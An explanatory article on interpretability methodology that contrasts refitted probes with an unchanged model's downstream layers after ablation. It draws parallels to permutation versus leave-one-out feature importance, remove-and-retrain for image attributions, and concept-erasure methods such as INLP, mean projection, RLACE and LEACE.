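# Ablation with a refitted probe: what a model uses and what remains decodable

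## Probes, ablation and the gap between decoding and use

Probing and ablation are techniques for studying the inside of a trained neural network. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of the network's input, such as the part of speech of a word, from the numbers the network computes on the way to its output. An ablation deletes part of those numbers. To test whether the network relies on a property to do its task, researchers often locate the property with a probe, delete what they located and measure what is left. Their conclusion can depend on how they measure what is left.

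### Activations, probes and projection

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a list of numbers. Each layer computes new lists from the previous layer's lists. The numbers at one layer and one token position are the activations there, and together they form a vector h, also called a representation. The layers after h make up the downstream computation c, which turns h and the vectors at other positions into the model's output.

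To build a probe for a property Z, a researcher runs the model on many inputs, stores h for each and labels it with the correct value of Z. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) gives the example of "The cat meows for dinner", for which a part-of-speech probe should return determiner, noun, verb, preposition, noun. Training changes only the probe's weights, not the model's. The researcher then tests the probe on inputs not used in training.

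The simplest probe is linear. For a property Z with two values, it computes w·h + b, where w is a weight vector with as many entries as h, w·h is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and b is a constant. The probe predicts one value of Z if the result is positive and the other if it is negative. Its prediction therefore depends only on how far h extends along the direction of w in activation space. For a property with more than two values, the probe uses a separate weight vector to score each value and predicts the one with the highest score. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe adds hidden layers, so it can distinguish values that no flat boundary separates.

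A probe's accuracy means little without the chance level, which is the accuracy of a guess that ignores h. Chance is 50% for two equally common values and 2% for fifty. If one value is much more common than the rest, chance is the accuracy of always guessing that value. Accuracy also depends on the choice of Z, because information that is hard to decode under one description may be easy to decode under another. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a small model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes reached only 62–75% when distinguishing black stones from white ones, but 99% at the fourth of seven layers when distinguishing "my" stones from "your" stones.

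Ablation by projection starts from a direction, often the one a probe has found. Scale w to length 1. Then h·w is the amount of h that lies along w, and subtracting it gives

h' = h − (h·w)w.

Because w·w = 1, the new vector satisfies h'·w = h·w − h·w = 0. For example, if h = (3, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8), then h·w = 2.6 and h' = (3 − 1.56, 1 − 2.08) = (1.44, −1.08), so h'·w = 0. Every input now has the same value along w, while its components at right angles to w are unchanged. The original probe therefore returns b for every input and gives them all the same label, but the remaining directions may still encode Z.

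### Why high accuracy does not show use

Even if a probe recovers the tense of a sentence almost perfectly, the model may not use tense. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give several reasons for this in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research. The probe may have found something that merely correlates with the property, as word frequency correlates with part of speech. Later layers may never use the information, which can be left over from earlier processing. Or the probe may be powerful enough to compute the property itself.

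Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied the last of these worries in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They used ELMo, a recurrent language model, and part-of-speech tagging, which has 45 tags in their corpus. To build what they called a control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag, drawn in proportion to how common the real tags are, and used it for every occurrence of the word. These labels have no linguistic content, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the word from h and memorising its label.

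The probes turned out to be good at this. The table gives accuracies in per cent for probes on ELMo's first layer.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Same MLP, much smaller hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the full-size MLP is nearly as accurate on the random task, so its 97.3% on real grammar is weak evidence about what ELMo had learned. Even the linear probe memorised a great deal of the random task. Hewitt and Liang named the difference between a probe's accuracy on the two tasks "selectivity". Researchers who intervene on networks also use that word for how little an intervention disturbs besides its target.

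The control also cast doubt on comparisons between layers. A linear probe did slightly better on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), which made it seem that the first layer held more grammatical information. But the gap between accuracy on real tags and on random tags was larger on the second layer, at 31.4 points against 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggested that a word's identity is easier to recover from the first layer, and that probes there rely on it.

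Others disputed how control tasks are constructed. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but always has the same label in a control task. It argued that the best possible model for the task is therefore a pure memoriser, and that the task looks little like language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reported a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, so it was the least selective in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had pointed to the opposite conclusion. Barez and colleagues still ask for the control as a baseline. But it only separates what the probe contributes from what h contributes, so a probe could pass it perfectly even if the layers after h don't use the property.

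Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether probes could decode a property from models trained on tasks for which it was useless. Their main task was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it, or does neither. From a standard collection of premise-hypothesis pairs, they kept only those in which both main verbs were in the past tense, about 70,000 for training. Tense was therefore constant and could not help with any decision. They made one similar set with only singular subjects and another with only singular objects. For comparison, they trained the same models on equally large samples of the ordinary data. They then probed both groups of models for the property, using sentences in which it varied.

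Probes scored about the same on models trained on restricted data as on models trained on ordinary data. In one recurrent model, a probe recovered tense with 82.8% accuracy after past-tense-only training and 82.9% after ordinary training, against a chance level of 50%. For subject number, the figures were 78.8% and 79.5%. Across all models and all three properties, probes on the restricted models scored between 72% and 83%. Memorised vocabulary cannot explain these scores, because the words that carried the property in the probe's test set did not occur in its training set.

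Much of the information came from the word embeddings the models started with, which are vectors for individual words learned earlier from other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings instead, the probes did far worse. For the simplest model, which just adds up its word vectors, tense accuracy fell from 83.7% to 60.1%. That was still above chance, and again it hardly mattered whether the property was useful for the training task.

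They then built an artificial task to remove the remaining doubt about what the data might contain. Premises and hypotheses were strings of the letters a and b, and a hypothesis followed from a premise if both began with the same letter. The experimenters inserted a letter c somewhere after the first position in a randomly chosen half of the strings. The c had no bearing on the task, yet a probe could tell well above chance whether a string contained it. Shrinking the model lowered the probe's accuracy but left task accuracy about the same, which suggests that networks keep information they don't need partly because they have spare capacity.

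These models were small, and the argument relies on training data in which the property could not have helped, so high probe accuracy cannot be a sign that it did. Nobody measured what the later layers did with tense. Still, a few clear counterexamples are enough to refute a general inference from decodability to use, and later work has found the same gap in much larger models. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined only trials in which a language model had picked the wrong candidate answer. It reports that in one condition a linear probe on the last layer recovered the right answer 73.9% of the time, 37 times the chance level. In Chameleon-7B, a model that handles images as well as text, *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found a probe accuracy of 1.000 at all 32 layers, while the causal effect of intervening was concentrated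 in a narrow part of the network.

### Harding's three criteria

Philosophers of cognitive science have long required more of a representation than that information can be decoded from it. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish whether a state carries information, whether that information would serve the system's goals, whether it is in a format that later stages could use, and whether they do use it. The retina's output, for example, contains the identity of the object in view, but no linear decoder can extract it. A rat's brain might hold the texture of a maze's walls in an accessible format, even though the texture doesn't help the rat find food. A successful linear probe is evidence that information is present in an accessible format, but it doesn't show whether later stages use that information.

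Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned the philosophical notion of representation into testable conditions for language models. On this account, the activations at some point in a model represent a property Z if they carry information about Z, the model uses that information to perform its task, and the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent Z. Harding offers these conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation and does not claim they are necessary and sufficient.

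A probe can show that h meets the information criterion. The mutual information between Z and h is I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h), the uncertainty about Z minus the uncertainty that remains once h is known. A probe's expected cross-entropy loss, the standard penalty for giving low probability to the right answer, is never smaller than H(Z | h). H(Z) minus the loss is therefore a lower bound on the information h carries about Z, and if this bound is positive, h carries some. A poor probe doesn't show that the information is absent, because a better probe might find it.

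Showing that a model uses information requires an intervention. Harding asks what would happen if one reduced the information that h bears about Z, left h otherwise unchanged, and let the system continue. If the output gets worse, the system was using the information. It is hard both to reduce that information and to leave the rest of h unchanged. No one knows how the downstream layers decode Z, so Harding uses probes as proxies for them. The intervention must make every successful probe that is a plausible proxy for those layers less certain about Z. Since h also carries information about other properties, probes for those properties must give nearly the same predictions after the intervention. In practice, a researcher can only train a handful of probes of each sort and treat them as a sample.

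The output must also get worse in the way we would expect if the model had lost the removed property. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% probability and "are" at 1%. If removing grammatical number moves these to 50% each, that is evidence that the model was using number. If the model instead switches to "was" at 99% and "were" at 1%, it still treats the subject as singular. Harding would take such an unexpected failure as a sign that the intervention had damaged some other property.

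The misrepresentation criterion is meant to explain errors. Harding imagines that BERT, an early transformer language model, wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and that someone attributes the error to BERT treating "waltzes" as a verb. One could test this explanation by altering h until the probes output "noun" and checking whether BERT then rates the sentence higher. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts a nearly identical information condition and a closely related condition on use, but drops the misrepresentation criterion on the ground that a mostly inaccurate representation can still support reliable success within a particular domain. This disagreement does not affect questions of reliance, because both accounts require the representation to play a part in what the system does.

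In Harding's scheme, researchers use probes to check what an intervention has done to h, and they judge whether the system uses a property by looking at the system's own output. Barez and colleagues likewise treat probing as a source of hypotheses and recommend following it with causal tests. Examples include amnesic probing, which removes a property from h and then runs the rest of the model, and interchange interventions, which replace part of h with its value on another input.

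There are two ways to test h' after an ablation. One is to train a new probe on h' and measure how well it predicts Z. The other is to feed h' to the old downstream layers and measure how well the model still does its task. The new probe can learn to use any trace of Z that the ablation missed, whereas the old layers keep the weights they had before the ablation.

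## What a refitted readout and an unchanged model each measure

The new probe can adapt to h', but the old downstream layers cannot. They may also differ in what they predict, since the probe predicts the property Z and the downstream layers predict Y, the correct answer to the model's task. A readout can be adapted to h' or not, and can predict Z or Y, so there are four possible scores.

| | Predicts the property Z | Predicts the task's answer Y |
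|---|---|---|
| Trained anew on h' | Refitted probe | Refitted task readout |
| Same as before the ablation | Frozen probe | The model's own downstream layers |

Suppose the task is natural language inference, the property is tense, and a researcher has deleted from h the direction that a tense probe found, leaving h'. The refitted probe measures how well a new classifier can still tell past from present using h'. The frozen probe is the old tense classifier applied to h' without retraining. For the refitted task readout, the researcher trains a new classifier on h' to predict whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. The model's own task performance is how accurately its original later layers answer that question when given h' instead of h. In some experiments the property is the answer to the task, as when both the model and the probe have to predict bracket depth. The two columns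 then share their labels, and the refitted probe is also a refitted task readout.

### What a refitted score depends on

Let F be the family of readouts that a researcher is prepared to train, such as all linear classifiers. A refitted score estimates the best result that any member of F could achieve:

lowest loss = minimum over f in F of E[loss(f(h'), label)].

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) built a theory of information on this minimum in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They use the cross-entropy loss and measure how much the minimum falls when the readout can see the representation, compared with when it can't. If F contains every possible function, the fall equals the ordinary mutual information. For a smaller F, it is the information that readouts in F can extract. A larger family never has a higher minimum, but with few training examples it may overfit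 and estimate that minimum poorly.

The formula contains h', the labels and F, but not the downstream computation c. If two models have identical layers up to h and undergo the same ablation, they produce the same h' for every input, even if all the later layers of one are replaced with random weights. The refitted probe therefore has the same training data in both cases and must get the same score. Sample size and randomness in training the probe do affect the measured score, but neither depends on c. The later layers can matter only indirectly, because they helped shape h during the model's training and a researcher might have used the model's output to choose what to delete.

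Of the four scores, only the model's own task performance depends on c. A frozen probe, like c, cannot adapt to the ablation, but it is the researcher's classifier and not part of the model, and researchers disagree about what its failure shows.

### Two models that share a representation

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a minimal case in which the scores disagree. A binary value y appears twice in h = (y, y), and the probe happens to use the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate leaves h' = (0, y). The old probe fails, but a refitted probe recovers y perfectly from the second coordinate. Task accuracy collapses if the downstream computation reads the first coordinate and is unchanged if it reads the second.

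Adding noise makes the two copies differ in quality. Let y be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let

x1 = y + noise with standard deviation 0.5,
x2 = y + noise with standard deviation 1,

where the two noises are independent and normally distributed. The representation is h = (x1, x2), and both the property and the task's answer are y. Model A outputs the sign of x1. It errs only if the noise pushes x1 past zero, which takes two standard deviations in the wrong direction, so it is right 97.7% of the time. Model B outputs the sign of x2, where one standard deviation is enough, and is right 84.1% of the time.

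The best linear probe uses both coordinates and weights each by the inverse of its noise variance, which gives 4x1 + x2. This equals 5y plus noise of variance 16 × 0.25 + 1 = 5. The noise must exceed 5/√5 ≈ 2.24 standard deviations to cause an error, so the probe is right 98.7% of the time.

The table shows what happens when the researcher deletes x1 by setting it to zero, and when they instead delete the probe's own direction, (4, 1), by projection. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

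| | Before | x1 deleted | Probe's direction deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refitted linear probe | 98.7 | 84.1 | 77.2 |
| Frozen linear probe | 98.7 | 84.1 | 50.0 |
| Model A | 97.7 | 50.0 | 22.8 |
| Model B | 84.1 | 84.1 | 77.2 |

With x1 removed, a refitted probe can use only x2, and it scores 84.1% whichever model the representation came from. Model A now gives the same answer to every input, so its accuracy falls to 50%. Model B doesn't use x1, so its accuracy doesn't change. The refitted score alone therefore can't show whether the model's accuracy fell to chance or stayed the same. Someone who saw only A's 50% might wrongly conclude that h' no longer contains information about y.

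The last column shows that an unchanged model can do worse than chance. Projecting out (4, 1) turns the first coordinate into (x1 − 4x2)/17, whose average value is −3y/17. Its sign is usually opposite to y's, so A, which still reads it the old way, is right only 22.8% of the time. A refitted probe can reverse the sign and get 77.2%. The frozen probe gets 50% because the projection removes exactly the direction it depends on. When only x1 was missing, it did as well as the refitted probe.

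### When refitted damage sets a floor

The refitted task readout constrains what the model can do under two conditions. The best accuracy that any readout in F can reach on the task from h is r(h), and the accuracy of the model's own downstream computation is m(h).

First, suppose that c belongs to F. Then c is one of the candidates over which r takes the best, so for any altered representation

m(h') ≤ r(h').

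If even the best refitted task readout is at chance, the model cannot be above chance.

Suppose also that c was optimal before the ablation, so that m(h) = r(h). Subtracting the inequality from this equation gives

m(h) − m(h') ≥ r(h) − r(h').

The left side is the damage to the model, and the right side is the damage to the best refitted readout. The refitted damage is therefore a lower bound on the model's damage. It is not an upper bound, because the model may have depended on exactly what the researcher deleted and be unable to switch to a substitute. Even when the refitted damage is zero, the model's damage could be any size.

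Model B does not meet the second condition. Its downstream computation is linear, so it belongs to the family, but it does not use x1, the better coordinate, and it scored 14.6 points below the best linear readout before the ablation. Deleting x1 lowered the refitted readout's score by 14.6 points and left B's unchanged. In general, if a model starts with a shortfall of g = r(h) − m(h), its damage is at least the refitted damage minus g. For B this lower bound is 14.6 − 14.6 = 0, which equals its actual loss. Model A started only 1.0 point short, so its lower bound is 13.6 points, and it lost 47.7.

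A deep downstream computation can break the first condition when the readouts are linear. Let y again be +1 or −1, and let h hold three numbers: a copy of y, and two random signs u and v whose product is y. Before the ablation, a linear probe can use the copy and is always right. After the ablation removes the copy, neither u nor v alone gives any information about y. A linear probe trained with cross-entropy loss can do no better than assign 50% to both answers on every input, and even the best straight boundary classifies only three of the four combinations of u and v correctly. But a network with a hidden layer can multiply u by v. If the model's later layers do this, the refitted linear probe does much worse than the original probe, while the model still predicts y perfectly.

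Xu and colleagues illustrate the general point with encryption. Decrypting a message adds no Shannon information, but it lets a reader of ordinary ability use the information already there. Similarly, the layers after h may make a property usable even if no linear probe can decode it from h.

One remedy is to give the readout the same architecture as the downstream layers, so that the family includes c. If training then starts from c's weights and keeps the best version found, the readout will do at least as well as c on the training examples. The readout also needs the same inputs as c. In a transformer, later layers combine h with vectors at other token positions, which may also contain the property. The performance of a readout given only h' is therefore not an upper bound on the performance of a model that can also use those vectors.

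The inequalities concern readouts for the task. If a refitted probe for Z falls to chance, that result is evidence about Y only if the task requires Z.

### Permuting a feature and relearning without it

Statisticians face the same choice when they measure the importance of an input feature. In the method that Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, the analyst keeps the trained model f, shuffles the values of feature j among the examples and records how much the loss rises:

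permutation importance = Σ [L(y, f(x with feature j shuffled)) − L(y, f(x))].

The other method is to drop the feature, train a new model f₋ⱼ on what remains and compare the two models:

relearning importance = Σ [L(y, f₋ⱼ(x without feature j)) − L(y, f(x))].

The second method is usually called *leave-one-covariate-out*, or LOCO. *xplainfi* (2026), which presents a software package for such measures, describes the result as the predictive value lost by leaving the feature out, and notes the extra computation needed to train another model for each feature. In a network, the fixed f corresponds to the unchanged downstream layers and f₋ⱼ to a refitted task readout.

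Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, compared the methods on simulated data in which they knew the right answer. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Features 1 to 5 had a weight of 1, feature 6 a weight of 0, and features 7 to 10 weights of 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. All ten were uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and independent, except that in one version of the data the first two had a correlation of 0.9. Hooker and Mentch drew 2,000 observations, trained a random forest, a small neural network and a linear model, ranked the features by permutation importance, and repeated this 50 times.

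With independent features, all three kinds of model gave the correct ranking. With correlated features, the linear models still ranked them correctly, but the forests and networks ranked features 1 and 2 above features 3, 4 and 5, which had the same weight as 1 and 2, and often above feature 9, which had a larger weight. Relearning instead moved features 1 and 2 down, because a model that has lost one of them can get most of the same information from the other.

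In a linear model where feature j has fitted weight β, its permutation importance is on average 2β² times the sum of its squared deviations from its mean. Its relearning importance is β² times the sum of squares of the part of the feature that the other features cannot predict. For two features that correlate at 0.9, that part is about 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the variance. Features 1 and 3 have equal weights and the same permutation importance, but relearning therefore gives feature 1 about a fifth of the importance of feature 3.

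This explains why relearning lowers the importance of correlated features, but not why permutation raises it in forests and networks. Hooker and Mentch attribute the increase to extrapolation. When two features rise and fall together, the training data contain no examples with a high value of one and a low value of the other. Shuffling one feature creates many such examples. If the features include sex and pregnancy, for instance, shuffling produces pregnant men. The fixed model's predictions for these examples depend on how that type of model behaves far from its training data.

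They illustrated this with two features, correlated at 0.9, of which only the first affected the outcome. The forests learned this correctly where there were data. In the corners of the feature space without data, a tree has to average over whichever training examples share a leaf with the new point, and these may lie at either end of the data. The predictions there depended on the irrelevant second feature, so shuffling it raised the loss. The neural networks' predictions differed more from one another farther from the data, which had a similar effect on the importance scores. A linear model fitted to data from a linear process did not have this problem because it extrapolates correctly. The problem therefore requires both correlated features and a flexible model.

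Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*. They reuse the ten-feature test and propose ways to restrict the shuffling so that the new points stay close to real ones. The same problem exists inside a network, since deleting a direction may produce activations that the later layers never received in training.

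Permutation and relearning can disagree because of extrapolation, but also because the model uses a feature it doesn't need. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which y and x1 are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, x2 is an exact copy of x1, and the model predicts y as x1 − x2. The prediction is always 0, which is the best possible, and the mean squared error is 1. If x1 is shuffled, the two terms no longer cancel and the error rises to 3. A model trained without x1 would also predict 0 and have an error of 1. Relearning therefore correctly shows that x1 is useless for predicting y, and permutation correctly shows that this model's output still depends on it.

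Something similar happened when Ewald and colleagues trained a linear model with interaction terms on 7,000 simulated observations. Two features were unrelated to the outcome but almost identical to each other, and the fitted model contained the term 0.36x1 − 0.36x2. This term had almost no effect on unpermuted data, but both features appeared relevant when permuted. Chamma, Engemann and Thirion (2023), in *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations*, showed that more test data does not fix this problem for linear models. If the training set stays fixed, the permutation importance of an irrelevant but correlated feature generally converges to a nonzero value. That value depends on the weight the model gave the feature, and is zero if the weight is zero. A nonzero importance can therefore be a false positive about the data even though it reflects a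 weight that the model does have.

Relearning has its own errors because it compares two models from separate training runs. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *Conditional Feature Importance revisited*, note that the runs may reach solutions of different quality, and that subtracting the losses does not cancel the resulting error. They favour a compromise, also used by Chamma and colleagues, in which the analyst predicts feature j from the other features, shuffles only the prediction errors among the examples and feeds the result to the fixed model. This removes what feature j alone contributes and keeps its relationship to the other features. They prove that, for a feature that adds nothing to the others, the score goes to zero if either the model or the prediction of feature j is accurate, whereas LOCO requires both of its models to be accurate.

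In *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) identify conditions under which a fixed model and a refitted one agree exactly. They distinguish between the predictive power a particular model gets from a subset of features and the most any model could get from that subset. To run the fixed model without some features, they average its output over the values those features could take, given the remaining ones. If the model was optimal with all the features and the loss is squared error or cross-entropy, this average is the optimal prediction from the remaining features. This no longer holds if the values are drawn without regard to the remaining features.

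Applied to the two noisy coordinates, their method averages model A's output over the values of x1 that are plausible given x2, instead of setting x1 to zero. If x2 is positive, x1 is probably positive too, so +1 is the more likely output. Choosing the more likely output each time gives A an accuracy of 84.1%, the same as the refitted probe, although A has no access to x2. The averaging step uses x2, so the way a researcher replaces the missing value can bring in information that the model itself would never have used.

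### Removing pixels and retraining

The same argument arose over image classifiers. Attribution methods score each pixel by its importance to a classifier's decision, and researchers had been testing these methods by deleting the top-scoring pixels and measuring how far the classifier's accuracy fell. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Sara Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) objected that a classifier may fail on such images simply because they look unlike its training data. Their alternative, *remove and retrain* (ROAR), replaces the top-scoring pixels with the average colour in both the training and test images, then trains five new networks from scratch on the altered data.

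An unaltered ImageNet classifier had an accuracy of 76.68%, which fell to 0.5% when a random 90% of each image's pixels were removed. Networks trained on images with 90% of the pixels missing reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the images was therefore still there, in a form the original network could not use.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that the retrained network is not the one whose decisions the attribution method was meant to explain. They argued that a fall in accuracy after retraining is still good evidence that the missing pixels were informative to the original model, but that the result is ambiguous if accuracy does not fall, because other pixels may contain the same information. This agrees with the floor derived above. The retrained networks have the same architecture as the original, so the original belongs to the family. If it was close to the best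 that training could achieve, it should lose about as much accuracy as they do, or more.

Hooker and colleagues also tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 features. The label was the sign of a number z, which affected only four of the features, while a shared noise term affected all 16. They deleted features from a linear model in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 that did not contain z. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it stayed level until all 12 were gone. They took this as proof that the method without retraining gives wrong results.

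That verdict depends on the question. The 12 features carry the shared noise, so a model can use them to estimate the noise and subtract it from the other four. The best linear model will therefore generally give them nonzero weights, and deleting them harms that model. A retrained model can cancel the noise using only the four remaining features. So the fall without retraining correctly shows what the first model used, and the flat curve with retraining correctly shows where the information about z lies.

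Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, criticize the benchmark for leaving out the original model. A ROAR score depends on the altered images and their labels, so an attribution method can improve its score without containing any more information about the classifier. They prove this with an input of two random bits whose label equals the first bit. A method that marks the first bit for deletion whatever the model does gets a perfect ROAR score.

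They then blurred the attribution maps of real methods. Blurring cannot add information about the model, yet one kind improved the average ROAR score in 74 of 81 comparisons and another in 76. This seems to be because blurred maps delete connected patches, which are harder to fill in from their surroundings than scattered pixels. The shape of the deleted area also mattered when the deletion was random and so unrelated to what a classifier uses. On photographs of birds, networks retrained with a random 90% of pixels deleted reached 61.95% accuracy, but they reached 5.33% when the same share was deleted as a single random rectangle.

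### The question each side takes itself to answer

The title of a 2020 paper by Chen, Janizek and colleagues, *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, states the disagreement. The paper is about Shapley values, which divide a model's prediction among its input features by measuring what each adds when it joins various groups of the others. This requires a rule for filling in the features not yet in the group. The interventional rule breaks their connection with the known features, and the conditional rule preserves it. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the interventional rule measures how the prediction would change if one forced a feature to a baseline value, and the conditional rule measures how the expected prediction changes once one observes the feature. Some statisticians have recommended the interventional rule for almost every purpose because the conditional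 rule confuses association with causation. Others prefer the conditional rule for managing financial risk because the interventional rule tests the model on implausible inputs.

Chen and colleagues think the choice between the interventional and conditional rules depends on the application. A customer who has been refused a loan wants to know what would change the decision of the bank's model. Using a model trained on real loan records, Chen and colleagues set each applicant's highest-ranked features to their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they ranked features by the interventional rule. A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug's success has little interest in one particular model. For this case, they simulated drug responses from 40 out of 1,000 genes and fitted a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. The conditional rule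 found more of the 40. But it can give credit to a feature that the model never receives. Under this rule, body mass index came out as important to a mortality model that didn't include it, because body mass index correlates with features that the model did include.

Researchers refit a readout to find out what can still be learned from the ablated activation h', regardless of how the model's own later layers would process it. Running the unchanged model on h' instead shows how the ablation affects those layers, and whether another network could have coped is irrelevant. A claim about reliance calls for the unchanged model because it is about what the existing layers do with h.

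A claim that a model needs a property requires both measurements, because it concerns what happens once the property is unavailable, and only a readout trained on h' can show that it is still available. Jiang therefore distinguishes between a model that is fragile to the loss of one coordinate and a model that needs the target itself. In the noisy example, A's collapse shows that it depends on x1. B stays at 84.1% because it reads y from x2, which was not deleted, so its steady score doesn't show that it has no use for y. Deleting x2 as well removes everything in h' that predicts y, which is the aim of erasure algorithms, and the refitted probe, model A and model B are then all at 50%.

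## How a property is removed from a representation

Erasure algorithms change h so that no readout in a chosen family can predict Z from the result. Most of them come from research on fairness, where the aim is to stop a classifier that screens job or loan applicants from using their gender or race. An early method for word vectors was to pick a direction by hand, such as the vector for "he" minus the vector for "she", and project it out. According to *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020), later tests showed that this only covered up the bias, because the rest of the vector still contained it.

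Anyone who receives the altered vectors can train a new classifier on them, so designers of erasure methods test their methods with refitted probes. An old classifier can fail even when the property is still decodable. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) trained BERT to predict people's professions from short biographies while preventing a second network from predicting gender. By the end of training, the second network's accuracy was close to chance, but new classifiers trained on the same representations recovered gender with over 99% accuracy.

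Residual decodability is the right measure for protecting an attribute, because someone could later train a new classifier to recover it. A test of reliance concerns a classifier that already exists, the downstream computation c.

### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues learned the directions from data instead of choosing them. Their method, *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), repeats three steps:

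1. Train a linear classifier to predict Z from the current vectors.
2. Project the vectors onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors on which its weights give zero. For a two-valued property, this means subtracting the component along w.
3. Train a new classifier on the result, and stop when it does no better than guessing the most common value.

Each round removes one dimension for a two-valued property, and the directions removed in different rounds are at right angles to one another. The result of a refitted probe determines when the rounds stop.

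"Null It Out" tested INLP on GloVe, a set of word vectors computed from how often words occur together, using the 7,500 most male-biased and the 7,500 most female-biased words. A linear classifier separated the two groups with 100% accuracy before the procedure and 49.3% after 35 rounds. Removing ten learned directions lowered accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten hand-picked ones, such as "woman" minus "man", lowered it only to 80.7%. For BERT's representations of biographies, the paper used 300 classifiers.

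### Removing one direction instead of many

INLP needs so many rounds because the direction that predicts Z best is usually not the direction along which the classes differ. In the earlier example with two noisy copies of y, the best probe used the direction (4, 1), and a refitted probe still scored 77.2% after that direction was removed. A second round of INLP would delete the only direction left and turn every vector into (0, 0). But the mean of h is (1, 1) when y is +1 and (−1, −1) when y is −1, so the classes differ along (1, 1). Projecting out that direction first gives ((x1 − x2)/2, (x2 − x1)/2), in which y cancels, so one projection is enough and part of h survives.

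This is *mean projection*, which Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*. It projects out the difference between the two class means,

w = μ₊ − μ₋.

INLP's usual classifier, a support vector machine, sets its boundary using the examples closest to that boundary, so most of each class can have no effect on it. The mean uses every example, although a few outliers can distort it. On the GloVe vectors, one mean projection had the same effect as 10 to 15 rounds of INLP.

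Haghighatkhah and colleagues also found that INLP's extra rounds had a side effect unrelated to gender. INLP raised the word vectors' correlation with human judgements of word similarity from 0.373 to 0.489, while mean projection left it at 0.373. When they added random projections after the mean projection, they got the same improvement, so it did not come from removing gender. They recommend mean projection for studies that remove a property to find out whether a model uses it, because researchers would otherwise attribute the effects of the surplus projections to the property.

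Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues reached a similar result by treating erasure as a game between two players. The first chooses a projection that removes k directions, and the second chooses the best linear predictor of Z from what remains. The first tries to maximize the second's loss. When the predictor is a linear regression, the solution is to remove the direction of covariance between h and Z, which for a two-valued property is again the difference between class means. They found no exact solution for classification, so they replaced the set of allowed projections with a larger, convex set, which made the game easier to solve by alternating gradient steps. They called this method *relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure* (RLACE).

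The table gives their accuracies in per cent for BERT's representations of biographies. They retrained the profession classifier after each projection, so the scores in both columns come from refitted classifiers.

| Removal | Gender | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3 | 79.1 |
| INLP, 1 direction | 99.0 | 79.1 |
| INLP, 100 directions | 53.2 | 71.9 |
| RLACE, 1 direction | 52.5 | 78.9 |
| RLACE, 100 directions | 52.8 | 77.3 |
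| Guessing the most common value | 53.5 | 30.0 |

Removing a single well-chosen direction prevented linear classifiers from detecting gender and barely affected the profession task. Removing only INLP's first direction had almost no effect, and by the time INLP had removed enough directions to hide gender, it had also removed information about professions.

### Linear guardedness and LEACE

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out exactly what a linear method has to achieve. A representation *linearly guards* Z if no linear predictor of Z has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss, such as cross-entropy. They proved that this holds if and only if every value of Z has the same mean vector:

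E[h' | Z = i] = E[h'] for every value i.

If the mean representation is the same for every value of Z, no linear predictor of Z can do better under a convex loss than one that gives every example the same output. A linear predictor's average output over the examples with Z = i is its output at their mean. Because the loss is convex, the average loss over those examples is at least the loss at that average output. When the means are equal, the average output is the same for every value of Z, so always predicting it does at least as well.

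The proof of the converse starts from the best constant guess under cross-entropy. The slope of the loss with respect to the probe's weights is proportional to the difference between the class means, so if the means differ, the slope is not zero. A small change in the weights then lowers the loss, so the representation does not guard Z.

Mean projection satisfies the condition, but so do many other transformations. Belrose and colleagues derived the one that changes h least in mean squared distance, and named it *least-squares concept erasure* (LEACE):

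LEACE(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ).

Here μ is the mean of h, and W is a whitening transformation, which makes the data's dimensions uncorrelated and equal in variance. P projects onto the directions in which the whitened data covary with Z, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. Without training a probe, the method centres and whitens h, isolates the part that covaries with Z, converts that part back to the original scale and subtracts it from h.

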